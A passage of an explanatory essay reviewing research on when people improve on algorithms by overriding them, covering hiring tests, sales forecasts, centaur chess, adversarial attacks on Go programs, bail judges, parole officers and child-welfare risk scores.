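The researchers measured overrides by counting exceptions. A recruiter made an exception by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one from the same pool went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. A recruiter with few green applicants and many vacancies has less choice, so the researchers divided the number of exceptions in each pool by the largest number possible for that pool. The average exception rate was 22%.

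They inferred from the pattern across recruiters that many of these exceptions were mistakes. If recruiters make exceptions only when they have learned something good about an applicant that the test missed, those who learn more will make more exceptions and get better hires. But recruiters who make more exceptions will get worse hires if the reason is that they like certain kinds of people or trust their interview impressions too much. Recruiters whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with recruiters at the same location with similar applicants. The recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so their bad management is unlikely to explain the difference.

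The records did not include job offers, which weakens the inference. If every green applicant turns down the job and the recruiter then hires a yellow one, the hire looks like an exception even though the recruiter did not choose to make one. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this should happen less often, and got similar results. They also considered whether recruiters were accepting shorter stays in exchange for better workers. Among the quarter or so of hires with data on output per hour, recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people.

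A recruiter might also make exceptions because the green applicants that month were unusually weak. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer than the person chosen first, though this estimate is imprecise. Among applicants passed over for a red one, green applicants stayed about 14% longer and yellow ones about 12% longer. This is the study's most direct evidence that the exceptions were bad, because it compares the person the recruiter chose with people the test rated higher. The comparison covers only applicants who were still available and were hired later, and they could differ from those who were never hired.

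Some recruiters who made few exceptions may have chosen them well, so these results don't show that every recruiter should have followed the test. Hoffman and colleagues warn that strict limits on exceptions could demoralise good recruiters or waste their knowledge. The researchers also expect judgement to be more useful in skilled jobs, where a questionnaire captures less of what matters.

### Why people override

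Private information explains some overrides, but people often intervene without any. In laboratory studies that Fildes and colleagues review, participants who had no extra information still adjusted statistical forecasts, apparently because they saw patterns in random ups and downs. In one, by Lim and O'Connor (1995), people kept adjusting even though a display showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

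Algorithm aversion is another reason. In their 2015 experiments, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make predictions, such as how well business students would do based on their application data. Some participants first watched a statistical model make predictions, some made their own, and others did both or neither. They all then chose whether to bet on the model or on a human forecaster, usually themselves. People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat the human, because its mistakes had put them off.

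People also seem to give machines less credit for success. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical sequences of right and wrong predictions and told them the source was an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised people's confidence most when they thought the source was human. If this holds in workplaces, people will be slow to trust a good algorithm as much as its record warrants.

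Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They again let people choose between a model's forecasts and their own, this time of students' standardised test scores, but let some of them adjust the model's forecasts. Those people were much more likely to choose the model and made more accurate forecasts as a result. The size of the allowed adjustment made little difference, and people still preferred the adjustable model when they could change its forecasts by only a few points.

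Whether this supports allowing overrides depends on the alternative. If people are free to ignore the model, letting them adjust its forecast instead improves accuracy because they end up closer to it. But if the organisation could simply use the model's output, the same adjustments may make the results worse. A tight limit on adjustments restricts the error they can add, since someone who can move a forecast by only five points can't make it more than five points worse. It also restricts how much they can improve the forecast when they know something important, such as that the student was ill on the day of the test.

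Aversion to algorithms is probably not the main reason for the edits in the sales data. The planners in the four companies gave the software's forecasts too much weight overall but overreacted to good news about the market. Stated preferences may also be a poor guide to behavior. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) found that they did not predict whether or how people used the advice. Making planners more comfortable with algorithms would do little to fix forecasts that are too high because the planner is hopeful or wants full shelves.

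Most of these people also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The companies' forecasting software did not reliably show planners whether their past edits had helped. Three of the four systems let planners record their reasons for an edit, but the planners did so too haphazardly to explain their decisions later. After an edit in the wrong direction, the manufacturers' planners got the direction wrong again 33% of the time in the next period, so most of these errors can't have come from being a month early.

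### Forecasts of world events

Forecasters also estimate the chance of events such as an election result or a ceasefire, and many now consult language models. These forecasts are probabilities, usually scored by squared error, so here too an edit in the right direction improves the expected score only if it is less than twice the gap between the model's forecast and the true chance. If a person raises a model's forecast from 70% to 90%, the edit helps only if the true chance is above 80%. If the true chance is 75%, the person is right that the model is too cautious but still makes the forecast less accurate.

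In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave human forecasters one of two language-model assistants. They designed one to give advice in the style of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, and the other to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened). They found that the assistants improved people's accuracy, but this does not show whether the forecasters improved on the model's own forecasts. To isolate the effect of human edits, a researcher would need to record the model's probability for each question, then the person's revision of it, and score both once the outcome is known.

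Averaging the two forecasts is an alternative to having a person edit the model's. If the model's error is *a* and the person's is *b*, the squared error of the average is

((*a* + *b*)/2)² = (*a*² + *b*²)/2 − (*a* − *b*)²/4

The last term is the accuracy gained when the person and the model disagree. If the model's forecast is 10 points too high and the person's is 14 points too low, the average is only 2 points too low, even though the person's forecast was worse. So averaging in a person's forecast can help even if the person is less accurate than the model and bad at judging when to overrule it, as long as their errors differ enough from the model's.

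The gain from averaging shrinks if people see the model's forecast first, because their errors then tend to resemble the model's. Fildes and colleagues tested averaging on their sales data, where the planners had already seen the software's figure, so averaging halved each edit. On the held-back data, this reduced the retailer's mean error on raised forecasts from 47.7% to 38.5%, still worse than the software's 30.3% alone. On forecasts that the manufacturers' planners had lowered, it increased the mean error from 29.8% to 49.3%, which undid most of the improvement from their edits.

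## Human and computer teams in chess and Go

A sales planner may know about a promotion that the forecasting software has no record of, but a chess player sees the same board as the chess program (or "engine"). To improve on the engine's move, the player has to judge the position better or know something about the opponent. People and engines have played as teams since 1998, and in the 2000s the teams appear to have been stronger than the engines alone.

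### Kasparov's experiment and the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes his next idea, that people and computers could play as partners. In 1998 he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both men could consult a chess engine. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with engines they drew 3–3. He concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Since both players had an engine, the match couldn't show whether either man improved on the engine's own moves.

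From 2005 to 2008 the website Playchess hosted eight "freestyle" tournaments, which anyone could enter with any mix of people and computers. In the first, human-led teams knocked out the chess supercomputer Hydra. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers, beating a grandmaster's team 2.5–1.5 in the final, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Both had club-level ratings. Kasparov took the result to mean that a good way of working with the computer matters more than chess skill or computing power.

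One surprising winner is weak evidence for a general rule, especially when a four-game match decides the title. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) say in *Modeling the Centaur* that teams of a human and a machine ("centaurs") consistently won these tournaments. But an entry built around Hydra won the second one, and it is unclear how much a person contributed to its moves.

### What the people did

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on their own experience or on what the engines agreed on. Each then explored different lines, and they compared the promising ones across two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They knew how each engine tended to evaluate certain kinds of positions. They also said they could overcome the "horizon effect", an engine's failure to detect consequences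 beyond the depth of its search.

They did much of their work before the game. In the third game of the final they switched to a backup opening, because they had found no good answer to their opponent's reply to their usual one. Stephen had tested the backup in hundreds of games on Playchess. Their opponent rarely played the defence he had chosen, so they picked a common move and expected him to give the common reply. Stephen had studied that line most. At move 16 they were still following their preparation and had gained two minutes on the clock, while their opponent had begun to spend two or three minutes on each move. They chose their moves partly using knowledge of the opponent that an engine analysing the board did not have.

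Later in the same game, Cramton and Stephen overrode their engines. Nearly all the engines rated a pawn advance best at move 23, but the two players moved the queen because they thought it would force their opponent to misplace his own queen. They advanced the pawn one move later and went on to win. Nobody knows whether the engines' move would also have won, or won sooner.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who wrote about freestyle chess in his 2013 book *Average Is Over*, has since played down the role of human chess judgement. In *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, on his blog Marginal Revolution, he says that the person usually decided which program to follow when the programs disagreed. Someone who does this well can beat every engine on the team without finding a move that all of them missed.

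Strong players were not obviously better at freestyle chess. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite a study by Krakowski and colleagues that found no relation between people's results in ordinary tournaments and their results in freestyle. Optum's profile of a successful three-person team reports that none of its members considered themselves accomplished players, and suggests that grandmasters sometimes do badly because they trust their own judgement over the machine's. The baseball experts who made too little use of a 70% accurate rule also trusted their own judgement too much.

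### Regan's comparison of teams and engines

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tried to measure the quality of the moves. For *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (2014), he, Biswas and Zhou took 129 games from the finals of three freestyle tournaments and 84 games that leading engines had played against each other in 2007–08. They used a strong engine, Rybka 3, to value every reasonable move in each position. The error of a move is the value of the best move minus the value of the one played. They then used a statistical model to estimate the chess rating of a player who would make similar choices.

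| Games analysed | Estimated rating, all moves | Estimated rating, first 60 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Freestyle finalists | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

On the standard rating scale, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The finalists' lead of 121 points over the engines of their time corresponds to a score of about 67%. But engines played much longer games than the teams did, and their estimated rating was lower when the late moves were included. When Regan and colleagues dropped everything after move 60, the lead fell to 56 points, or a score of about 58%. It was still unlikely to be chance. By 2013 it had almost disappeared, since engines alone were within 16 points of the earlier teams.

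Regan worried that many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so Rybka might overrate their moves. His web page *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* reports a broader analysis with a different engine, Stockfish 4. It compares 850 performances from all eight freestyle tournaments with 849 by computers from the same years on three measures: how often a player chose the move Stockfish rated best, the average error per move, and the same error adjusted for how lopsided the position was. The adjustment accounts for players making larger errors when one side is well ahead.

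Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places for matching Stockfish's moves, but slightly less than an even share of the top places on either measure of error. A difference in style may explain the mismatch. Regan and colleagues found that the teams steered games into more "forcing" positions, in which only one move avoids a quick defeat or keeps an advantage. The best move in such a position stands out, so a player will match the analysing engine more often without necessarily playing better chess. The people on the teams clearly changed how the games went, but the evidence that they improved the quality of play is mixed.

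Neither analysis isolates the effect of overrides. The rating estimates compare the best teams from a large field with engines running on standard home computers, and the teams could use several engines at once and any hardware. Some freestyle entries were engines playing without a person. But the engines in the 2007–08 matches had more thinking time than the teams, which would tend to make the teams look worse. Most importantly, nobody recorded what each team's engines recommended before the team moved, so we can't count how often overrides replaced bad moves rather than good ones.

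### Whether the human became a liability

Human-led teams were still winning in 2014, when Anson Williams and his helpers won the Freestyle Battle (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). The event had 30 invited players from freestyle, pure computer chess and correspondence chess, and Nickel's *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) called it arguably the strongest computer chess tournament ever. But a preliminary analysis of the games by Regan and colleagues found no sign that the teams played better moves than the engines of the day.

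Both results can be true if people won by choosing the right opening for the opponent. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, who played in the same event, prepared for a game against an engine playing automatically. He knew what it was likely to play, chose an opening he thought gave him better winning chances against engines, and won. An opponent that never varies is vulnerable to this kind of preparation, however good its moves are on average. This is a real human contribution, but a program could also study its opponent's past games.

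People also introduced errors that an engine would not make. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists freestyle games that were decided by a mistaken input, including one in which a player entered the wrong rook move and let the opponent keep a queen. Another player resigned under time pressure because he thought he had blundered, though his position was only slightly worse. Such errors were rare, but when the engine's moves are nearly always good, a few human errors can outweigh everything the person adds.

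In a 2018 comment reposted on the forum LessWrong (avturchin, 2018, *Gwern about centaurs*), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that engines were always going to keep improving until the human partner became a net liability, and that in chess the useful partnership had lasted barely a decade. The 2017 Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament, offers some support for this. An engine playing alone finished first, and the best human-led team came third. Neither this result nor the amateurs' win in 2005 settles the matter, because each comes from a single tournament.

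Cowen's more recent view is that the person has become redundant. He says that for years single engines were so strong that choosing between them made no sense. The choice matters again now that leading engines work on quite different principles, but a program makes it instead of a person. He cites a system from Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind that combines up to ten differently trained versions of the chess program AlphaZero. It outperformed AlphaZero alone, both in play and on puzzles designed to defeat chess engines. Similarly, the designers of the intensive-care score improved its formula until it outperformed the doctors who had beaten an earlier version.

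### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use engines. Many say they still contribute. For *Talking modern correspondence chess*, Nastasio (2018) interviewed Wolff Morrow, who was then ranked ninth in the United States and had used the same computer since 2008. Morrow said that someone with a powerful computer could reach a fairly decent rating by copying the engine, but could not reach the top that way.

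His own method was to play out the engine's suggested plans for several moves, assess where they led, then go back and have the engine analyse moves that neither he nor the engine had examined. He sometimes worked through the candidate moves by piece, taking all the pawn moves, then all the knight moves. He didn't always choose the engine's highest-rated move. He also searched opponents' past games for openings in which nobody had properly tested them.

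Most of this is directing the search, which could plausibly help. An engine can't explore every line, so a person who points it at a neglected one may find something the engine would have taken much longer to reach. Jon Edwards, a world correspondence chess champion, has described spending 38 moves manoeuvring an opponent into advancing a pawn one square. He thought no computer would find this plan, but he still couldn't win the game.

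We can't tell from the results of correspondence games whether such plans add anything. Morrow said draws were becoming more common, and he expected that within 25 years a careful player with the strongest engine and a good database would never need to lose. Edwards reportedly won only two games in his championship final, one after an opponent entered the wrong move and the other after an opponent withdrew.

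If nearly every game is a draw, the people may be adding nothing, both players may be improving on their engines by about the same amount, or one may be improving on the engine but not by enough to win. A chess player can make slightly inferior moves without losing, so better moves often don't change the result. To measure what the people add, we need to compare a team with its own engine, but these tournaments match teams against each other.

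Even if somebody arranged that comparison, draws would make a small advantage hard to detect. Suppose a team playing against its own engine wins 3% of games, loses 2% and draws 95%. Its average score is 50.5%, and the standard deviation of a single result is about 0.11. The advantage of half a percentage point would be twice its standard error only after about 2,000 games, which could take decades at correspondence speed.

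### Experiments with mixed play

Nobody seems to have published a good test of overrides in chess. In such a test, the engine would choose a move, a person would accept or replace it, and the researchers would record both moves. Engines could then play out the game many times from the position after each move to see which move did better. This would show how often people replace bad moves and how often they replace good ones, which we need for the break-even ratio. The results wouldn't depend on who won the original game.

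The existing trials do not establish whether a person's choices improve on the engine's. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, a grandmaster used Rybka against the newer Stockfish, so the result combines the grandmaster's effect with the difference between the engines. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied when people switch between more and less control in a form of chess where the person and the AI split control of each move, for example with the person choosing a piece and the AI deciding where it goes.

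Shoresh and Loewenstein came closest, but they simulated the person with Maia, a program trained only on human games that plays at the level of a strong amateur. They paired Maia with a version of Leela, a program that learned by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a "manager" chose between their moves. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, and a score of 1 would mean winning every game.

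Shoresh and Loewenstein first paired Maia with a version of Leela that was about as strong. Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35. With another copy of Stockfish as manager, the team scored 0.48, which is synergy. Making this manager much stronger raised the team's score only to 0.50, although the manager would have scored 0.94 choosing its own moves. They think the stronger manager added so little because it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when the weaker programs would have to follow up. A manager that had learned from experience which partner did better in which positions scored 0.54, without seeing the moves they proposed.

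They then paired the same Maia with increasingly strong partners. Both managers still improved on Leela at the first step, but neither did at the next two. An "oracle", which could simulate how the opponent would reply, still made large gains by occasionally using Maia's move. So the weaker player could still help, but only in a few important positions that the realistic managers couldn't identify. Some of the oracle's gain probably came from exploiting an opponent whose replies it could predict, so the result may overstate what a human partner could add against an unfamiliar opponent.

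### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

Gwern thought that human partners stayed useful for even less time in Go, a year at best after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go programs soon became far stronger than any person. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that a much weaker player could still beat such a program.

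Researchers trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Yet it does not play Go well, and people can beat it easily, as Shoresh and Loewenstein note. Since KataGo beats people, the three form a cycle. A rating scale that gives each player a single number can't represent this cycle, because it implies that anyone who can beat the stronger of two players should also beat the weaker.

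The attack that people could learn depends on the basic Go rule that a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps treating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and losing so many stones usually loses the game. Human experts learned the attack and consistently beat superhuman programs with it, without a computer's help.

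KataGo can be superhuman and still make this mistake because a program's strength is an average over the positions that normally arise. Suppose such rings appear in one position in 100,000 and the program misjudges every one. This lowers its overall accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points, and training does little to correct the error if rings rarely appear in the training games. But an opponent who knows the weakness can create a ring in almost every game. In these positions the program is usually wrong, so the break-even ratio is close to zero and even a mediocre player who recognises the ring should override it.

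An amateur can recognise the ring by counting the empty points around one group, without being better than KataGo at Go overall. But the people who beat KataGo had studied an attack that a computer discovered by playing a great many games. Someone who had only watched KataGo play might not have noticed the weakness, or known which of KataGo's many strange-looking moves to block.

KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others: repeatedly training a new attacker and then retraining the program against it, and building a Go program on a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so a person who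 had learned to watch for rings might still catch errors that the retrained programs make. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a person would step in at the right moments, or how many good moves they would block.

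## Bail judges and child-welfare screeners who overrule a risk score

One large mid-Atlantic city in the United States has recorded a risk algorithm's recommendation for each bail defendant, the judge's decision and, if the defendant went free, what happened next. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used 37,855 of these cases, decided by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020, to test whether overriding the algorithm made decisions more accurate. Overrides made decisions less accurate on average, although a minority of judges improved on the algorithm.

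### What the judges saw

A bail judge decides whether someone charged with a crime stays in jail or goes free until the case ends. In this city the law directs judges to release most defendants and to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends. The judge receives a report that scores the defendant from 1 to 6 on each of these risks. A simple points system produces the scores from facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges. The algorithm recommends detention only for people with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of cases.

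The report also includes facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as the defendant's address, details of the alleged offence and any concerns a pretrial officer has noted. Judges generally used this report to make their decision before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The researchers could therefore see most of the information that the judges had but the algorithm didn't use.

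Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants the algorithm would have detained, and detained 12% of those it would have released. The researchers counted defendants as detained if they stayed in jail because they couldn't pay bail, so judges may have expected some of the 12% to pay and go home.

### Selective labels

A detained defendant can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. This is the selective-labels problem, which also weakened the Pennsylvania parole study. It is so severe here that the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on how many detained defendants would have behaved well if released.

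Judges also differ in how many people they want to release. A judge who agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier but wants to detain more people will override it without claiming to predict better. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

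Suppose the judge and the algorithm would each release 80 of 100 defendants but disagree about 20 of them. The judge frees ten whom the algorithm would detain, and detains ten whom it would free. The judge has chosen better only if fewer of the first ten would commit misconduct than of the second ten. But the second ten are in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved. They did this by using the differences between judges:

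1. The court assigns judges by shift, so judges on comparable shifts see similar defendants, almost as if at random. Take all the defendants whose scores fall below some cut-off. If one judge released every one of them, their misconduct rate would show what the algorithm would achieve by releasing that group, and it would hold for the other judges' defendants too.
2. Few judges release everyone in such a group, but many release most of them. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among those released, drew the best-fitting line through the points, and read off the value at 100% release. For all defendants together this gave a misconduct rate of 14.7%. For those the algorithm recommended releasing, it gave 13.8%.
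3. They repeated this for other cut-offs and joined up the results, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at any release rate from about 70% to 100%.
4. They compared each judge's actual misconduct rate with the algorithm's at the same release rate. They then adjusted for chance, because a judge with few cases can easily look better or worse than they are.

Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. Across all judges, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. For a judge who releases 80 of 100 defendants, that is roughly two more people who miss court or get arrested. They kept the 90% figure in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

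They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. Random release would give the same misconduct rate as releasing everyone, an estimated 14.7%, but the rate among the people the judges actually released was 15.9%. This result is less certain because the 1.2-point gap is about as large as the standard error of the 14.7% estimate, and the 69% has a standard error of 14 points.

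The 90% figure depends less on the fitted lines. When the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any possible behaviour by the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A more sophisticated machine-learning model would have beaten 95% of them.

A judge might do badly on this measure because she has other priorities, such as preventing violence over preventing missed court dates, but 91% of judges still did worse when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. The more accurate judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants with the same risk more equally, so the less accurate judges were probably not trading accuracy for racial fairness.

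### What the more accurate judges did

The remaining 10% of judges had lower misconduct rates than the algorithm at the same release rate. Luck is unlikely to explain all the variation between judges, because their performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second. The estimates were too noisy to identify every judge in the top tenth, so to study what good judges did differently, the researchers compared the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm (the weaker group) with all the others (the stronger group). On average, misconduct was 3.5 points above the algorithm's rate in the weaker group and 1.5 points below it in the stronger group.

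The stronger judges did not override the algorithm less often than the others, whereas the more successful recruiters in the hiring study made fewer exceptions to the job test. Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group, but that could be chance, given how many characteristics were tested.

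To find out where the difference came from, Angelova and colleagues built statistical models of the judges' decisions, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians, using only facts that the algorithm also used. The models of the stronger and weaker judges performed about equally well, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than their model, so they seem to have gained from something outside the algorithm's data. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, and would have done better by sticking to their usual habits.

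The weaker judges gave too much weight to some kinds of private information and too little to others. They were less likely than the stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact helped much to predict misconduct. They were more likely to release people when the pretrial officer had noted a serious concern, such as a threat to others, although these concerns did predict misconduct.

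The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. Such a case is very weak evidence about the next defendants, and a different judge had usually made the original release decision. Across all judges, the extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct among the defendants they released.

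In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances when deciding whether to require bail, and less on demographics such as race. Their decisions were consistent with these answers. Weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money bail, although the report had no information on what a defendant could afford. Stronger judges more often ordered drug or alcohol treatment, supervision, or no contact with the victim.

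These conditions make it harder to conclude that the stronger judges predict better. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she releases the same people as other judges. Private information may also explain less of the stronger judges' advantage than it first appears to. When the researchers added the report's other facts to their models, the model of the stronger judges still did no better than the algorithm. The researchers therefore could not identify the source of most of these judges' advantage. It could be a better reading of the report, knowledge from outside it, or the conditions the judges set. Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on causes suggestive.

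### The Wisconsin trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases in which a judge chose between requiring cash bail and releasing the person on a signature. In a randomly chosen half of them, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool that uses age and roughly eight facts about criminal history, and a recommendation based on its scores.

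In the trial, showing the judge the recommendation reduced how often the judge disagreed with it from about 30% of cases to about 25%. But the error rate did not detectably change, which suggests that the changed decisions helped about as often as they hurt.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the tool would have done alone. No group in the trial left the decision to the tool, so some outcomes were again missing. If the tool recommended cash bail and the judge released the person without it, the researchers could see whether the recommendation was wrong. If the tool recommended release without cash bail and the judge required it, they couldn't know what the person would have done, so they calculated results for the most and least favourable possibilities. Even allowing for this uncertainty, the tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. In the full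 sample, its overall error rate was clearly higher than the judge's only when the outcome was new violent crime.

Much of this gap may come from how often the tool recommended cash bail, rather than from how well it ranked people by risk. The tool recommended it in about 36% of cases, while the judge, without seeing the tool, required it in 25%. Only about 5% of the people in the trial went on to commit a new violent crime. If roughly the same share would have done so without bail, imposing cash bail at random on 36% of people would be wrong about 37% of the time, and imposing it at random on 25% would be wrong about 28% of the time. The second error rate is lower only because cash bail is imposed less often.

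At most about one in seven of the people for whom the tool recommended cash bail could have been among that 5%. If accuracy is measured only by violent crime and all errors count equally, a judge could improve on the tool by overriding every one of its cash-bail recommendations. Few courts would want to count the errors equally, because a violent crime does more harm than unnecessary cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore varied the weights. The judge did better than the tool as long as a missed violent crime was given less than about three times the weight of unnecessary cash bail. Above that, the data did not show that either was better.

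The two studies are therefore compatible. The tools differed, and so did the decisions, since people in Dane County could pay cash bail and go free. Most importantly, Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested who could better tell risky defendants from safe ones, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested whether a court would make fewer errors by adopting the recommendations unchanged. An algorithm can rank people better than a judge and still recommend detention or bail too readily. A court in this position should change the cut-off before it concludes that the judge predicts better. The Wisconsin figures are also interim, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

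Judges may follow or reject a recommendation for reasons unrelated to prediction. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because they made leniency less risky for the judge. Such large effects may be unusual. Dyevre's research review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concluded that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

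### Parole officers who change the level of supervision

An algorithm also gives parole officers in Georgia a risk score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 parolees whose scores were close to a boundary between levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941. Within three years, police had rearrested 55% of the first group, 63% of the second, and 62% of those whose officers followed the recommendation. The researchers conclude that stricter overrides reduced reoffending and that lighter ones had no significant effect.

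This is weak evidence that the officers predicted better than the algorithm. Supervision is meant to prevent crime, so if it works, stricter overrides would reduce rearrests even if officers chose people at random. Showing that officers chose well would require evidence that extra supervision helped the people they picked more than it would have helped others with the same score. The parolees whose scores officers overrode also differed from other parolees in ways that could affect rearrest. For example, those supervised more strictly had served longer in prison and had fewer past drug arrests. Finding no significant effect of lighter supervision also does not establish that it was harmless.

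### Call workers and a faulty child-welfare score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a chance to see whether child-welfare workers notice an algorithm's errors. The county's hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Call workers decide which cases to send for investigation. Since August 2016 they have had a risk score from 1 to 20, which uses county records to estimate how likely the authorities are to remove a child from the home or to receive another call about the child. If the removal score is 18 or more, the software flags the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

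The fault made database queries return zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with what the workers did.

Workers often caught scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. They sent cases that should have carried the mandatory flag for investigation at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They sent 66% of the cases that the software flagged for investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

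The investigators' later decisions supported the workers' judgement. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15 whom workers sent on for investigation, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But the county had this information only for families it investigated, so selective labels are a problem here too.

Workers can follow wrong scores less often than correct ones and still fall short of the break-even ratio. They dropped 34% of all flagged cases and 43% of the wrongly flagged ones. At those rates, more than half of the dropped flags would have been wrong only if more than about 40% of all flags were wrong, which seems unlikely because most displayed scores were right or nearly right. This standard is demanding, however, because a correct flag doesn't always make an investigation the right choice.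 Workers also have to consider what the caller said, whether someone has recently investigated the family, and how many cases the county can handle.

The study also measures workers mainly against the score the software should have displayed. It therefore shows that they could correct a broken algorithm, but not whether they could improve on a working one. The finding is still useful because any institution that relies on software will sometimes get bad data.

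The workers could do this because they heard the call or its details and could look up for themselves the county records that fed the model. The software gave them a score without listing its inputs, so they couldn't see the false zeros, but they could see that the score was low for a family with a long record of earlier problems. Such a record, like the cast on Meehl's professor, is easy to check and clearly relevant. The bail judges had a harder task because their algorithm was working as intended, and they had to find weaknesses in its predictions without an obvious conflict to alert them.

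De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience also helped, because the workers had learned to read the county's records before the score existed. Workers who start with the score may never develop that skill. Explaining the score by listing the model's inputs might have shown workers the zeros, or it might have persuaded them that they didn't need to open the records themselves.

To find out whether overrides of a working score protect children, researchers would need a comparison like the one for bail judges. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* notes that different kinds of calls come in at different times, so workers on different shifts don't handle comparable cases. Researchers could compare workers on similar shifts, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges. They would also need a measure of harm, such as later hospital visits for injuries, that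 covers the families nobody investigated.

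## Radiologists given a chest X-ray model's predictions

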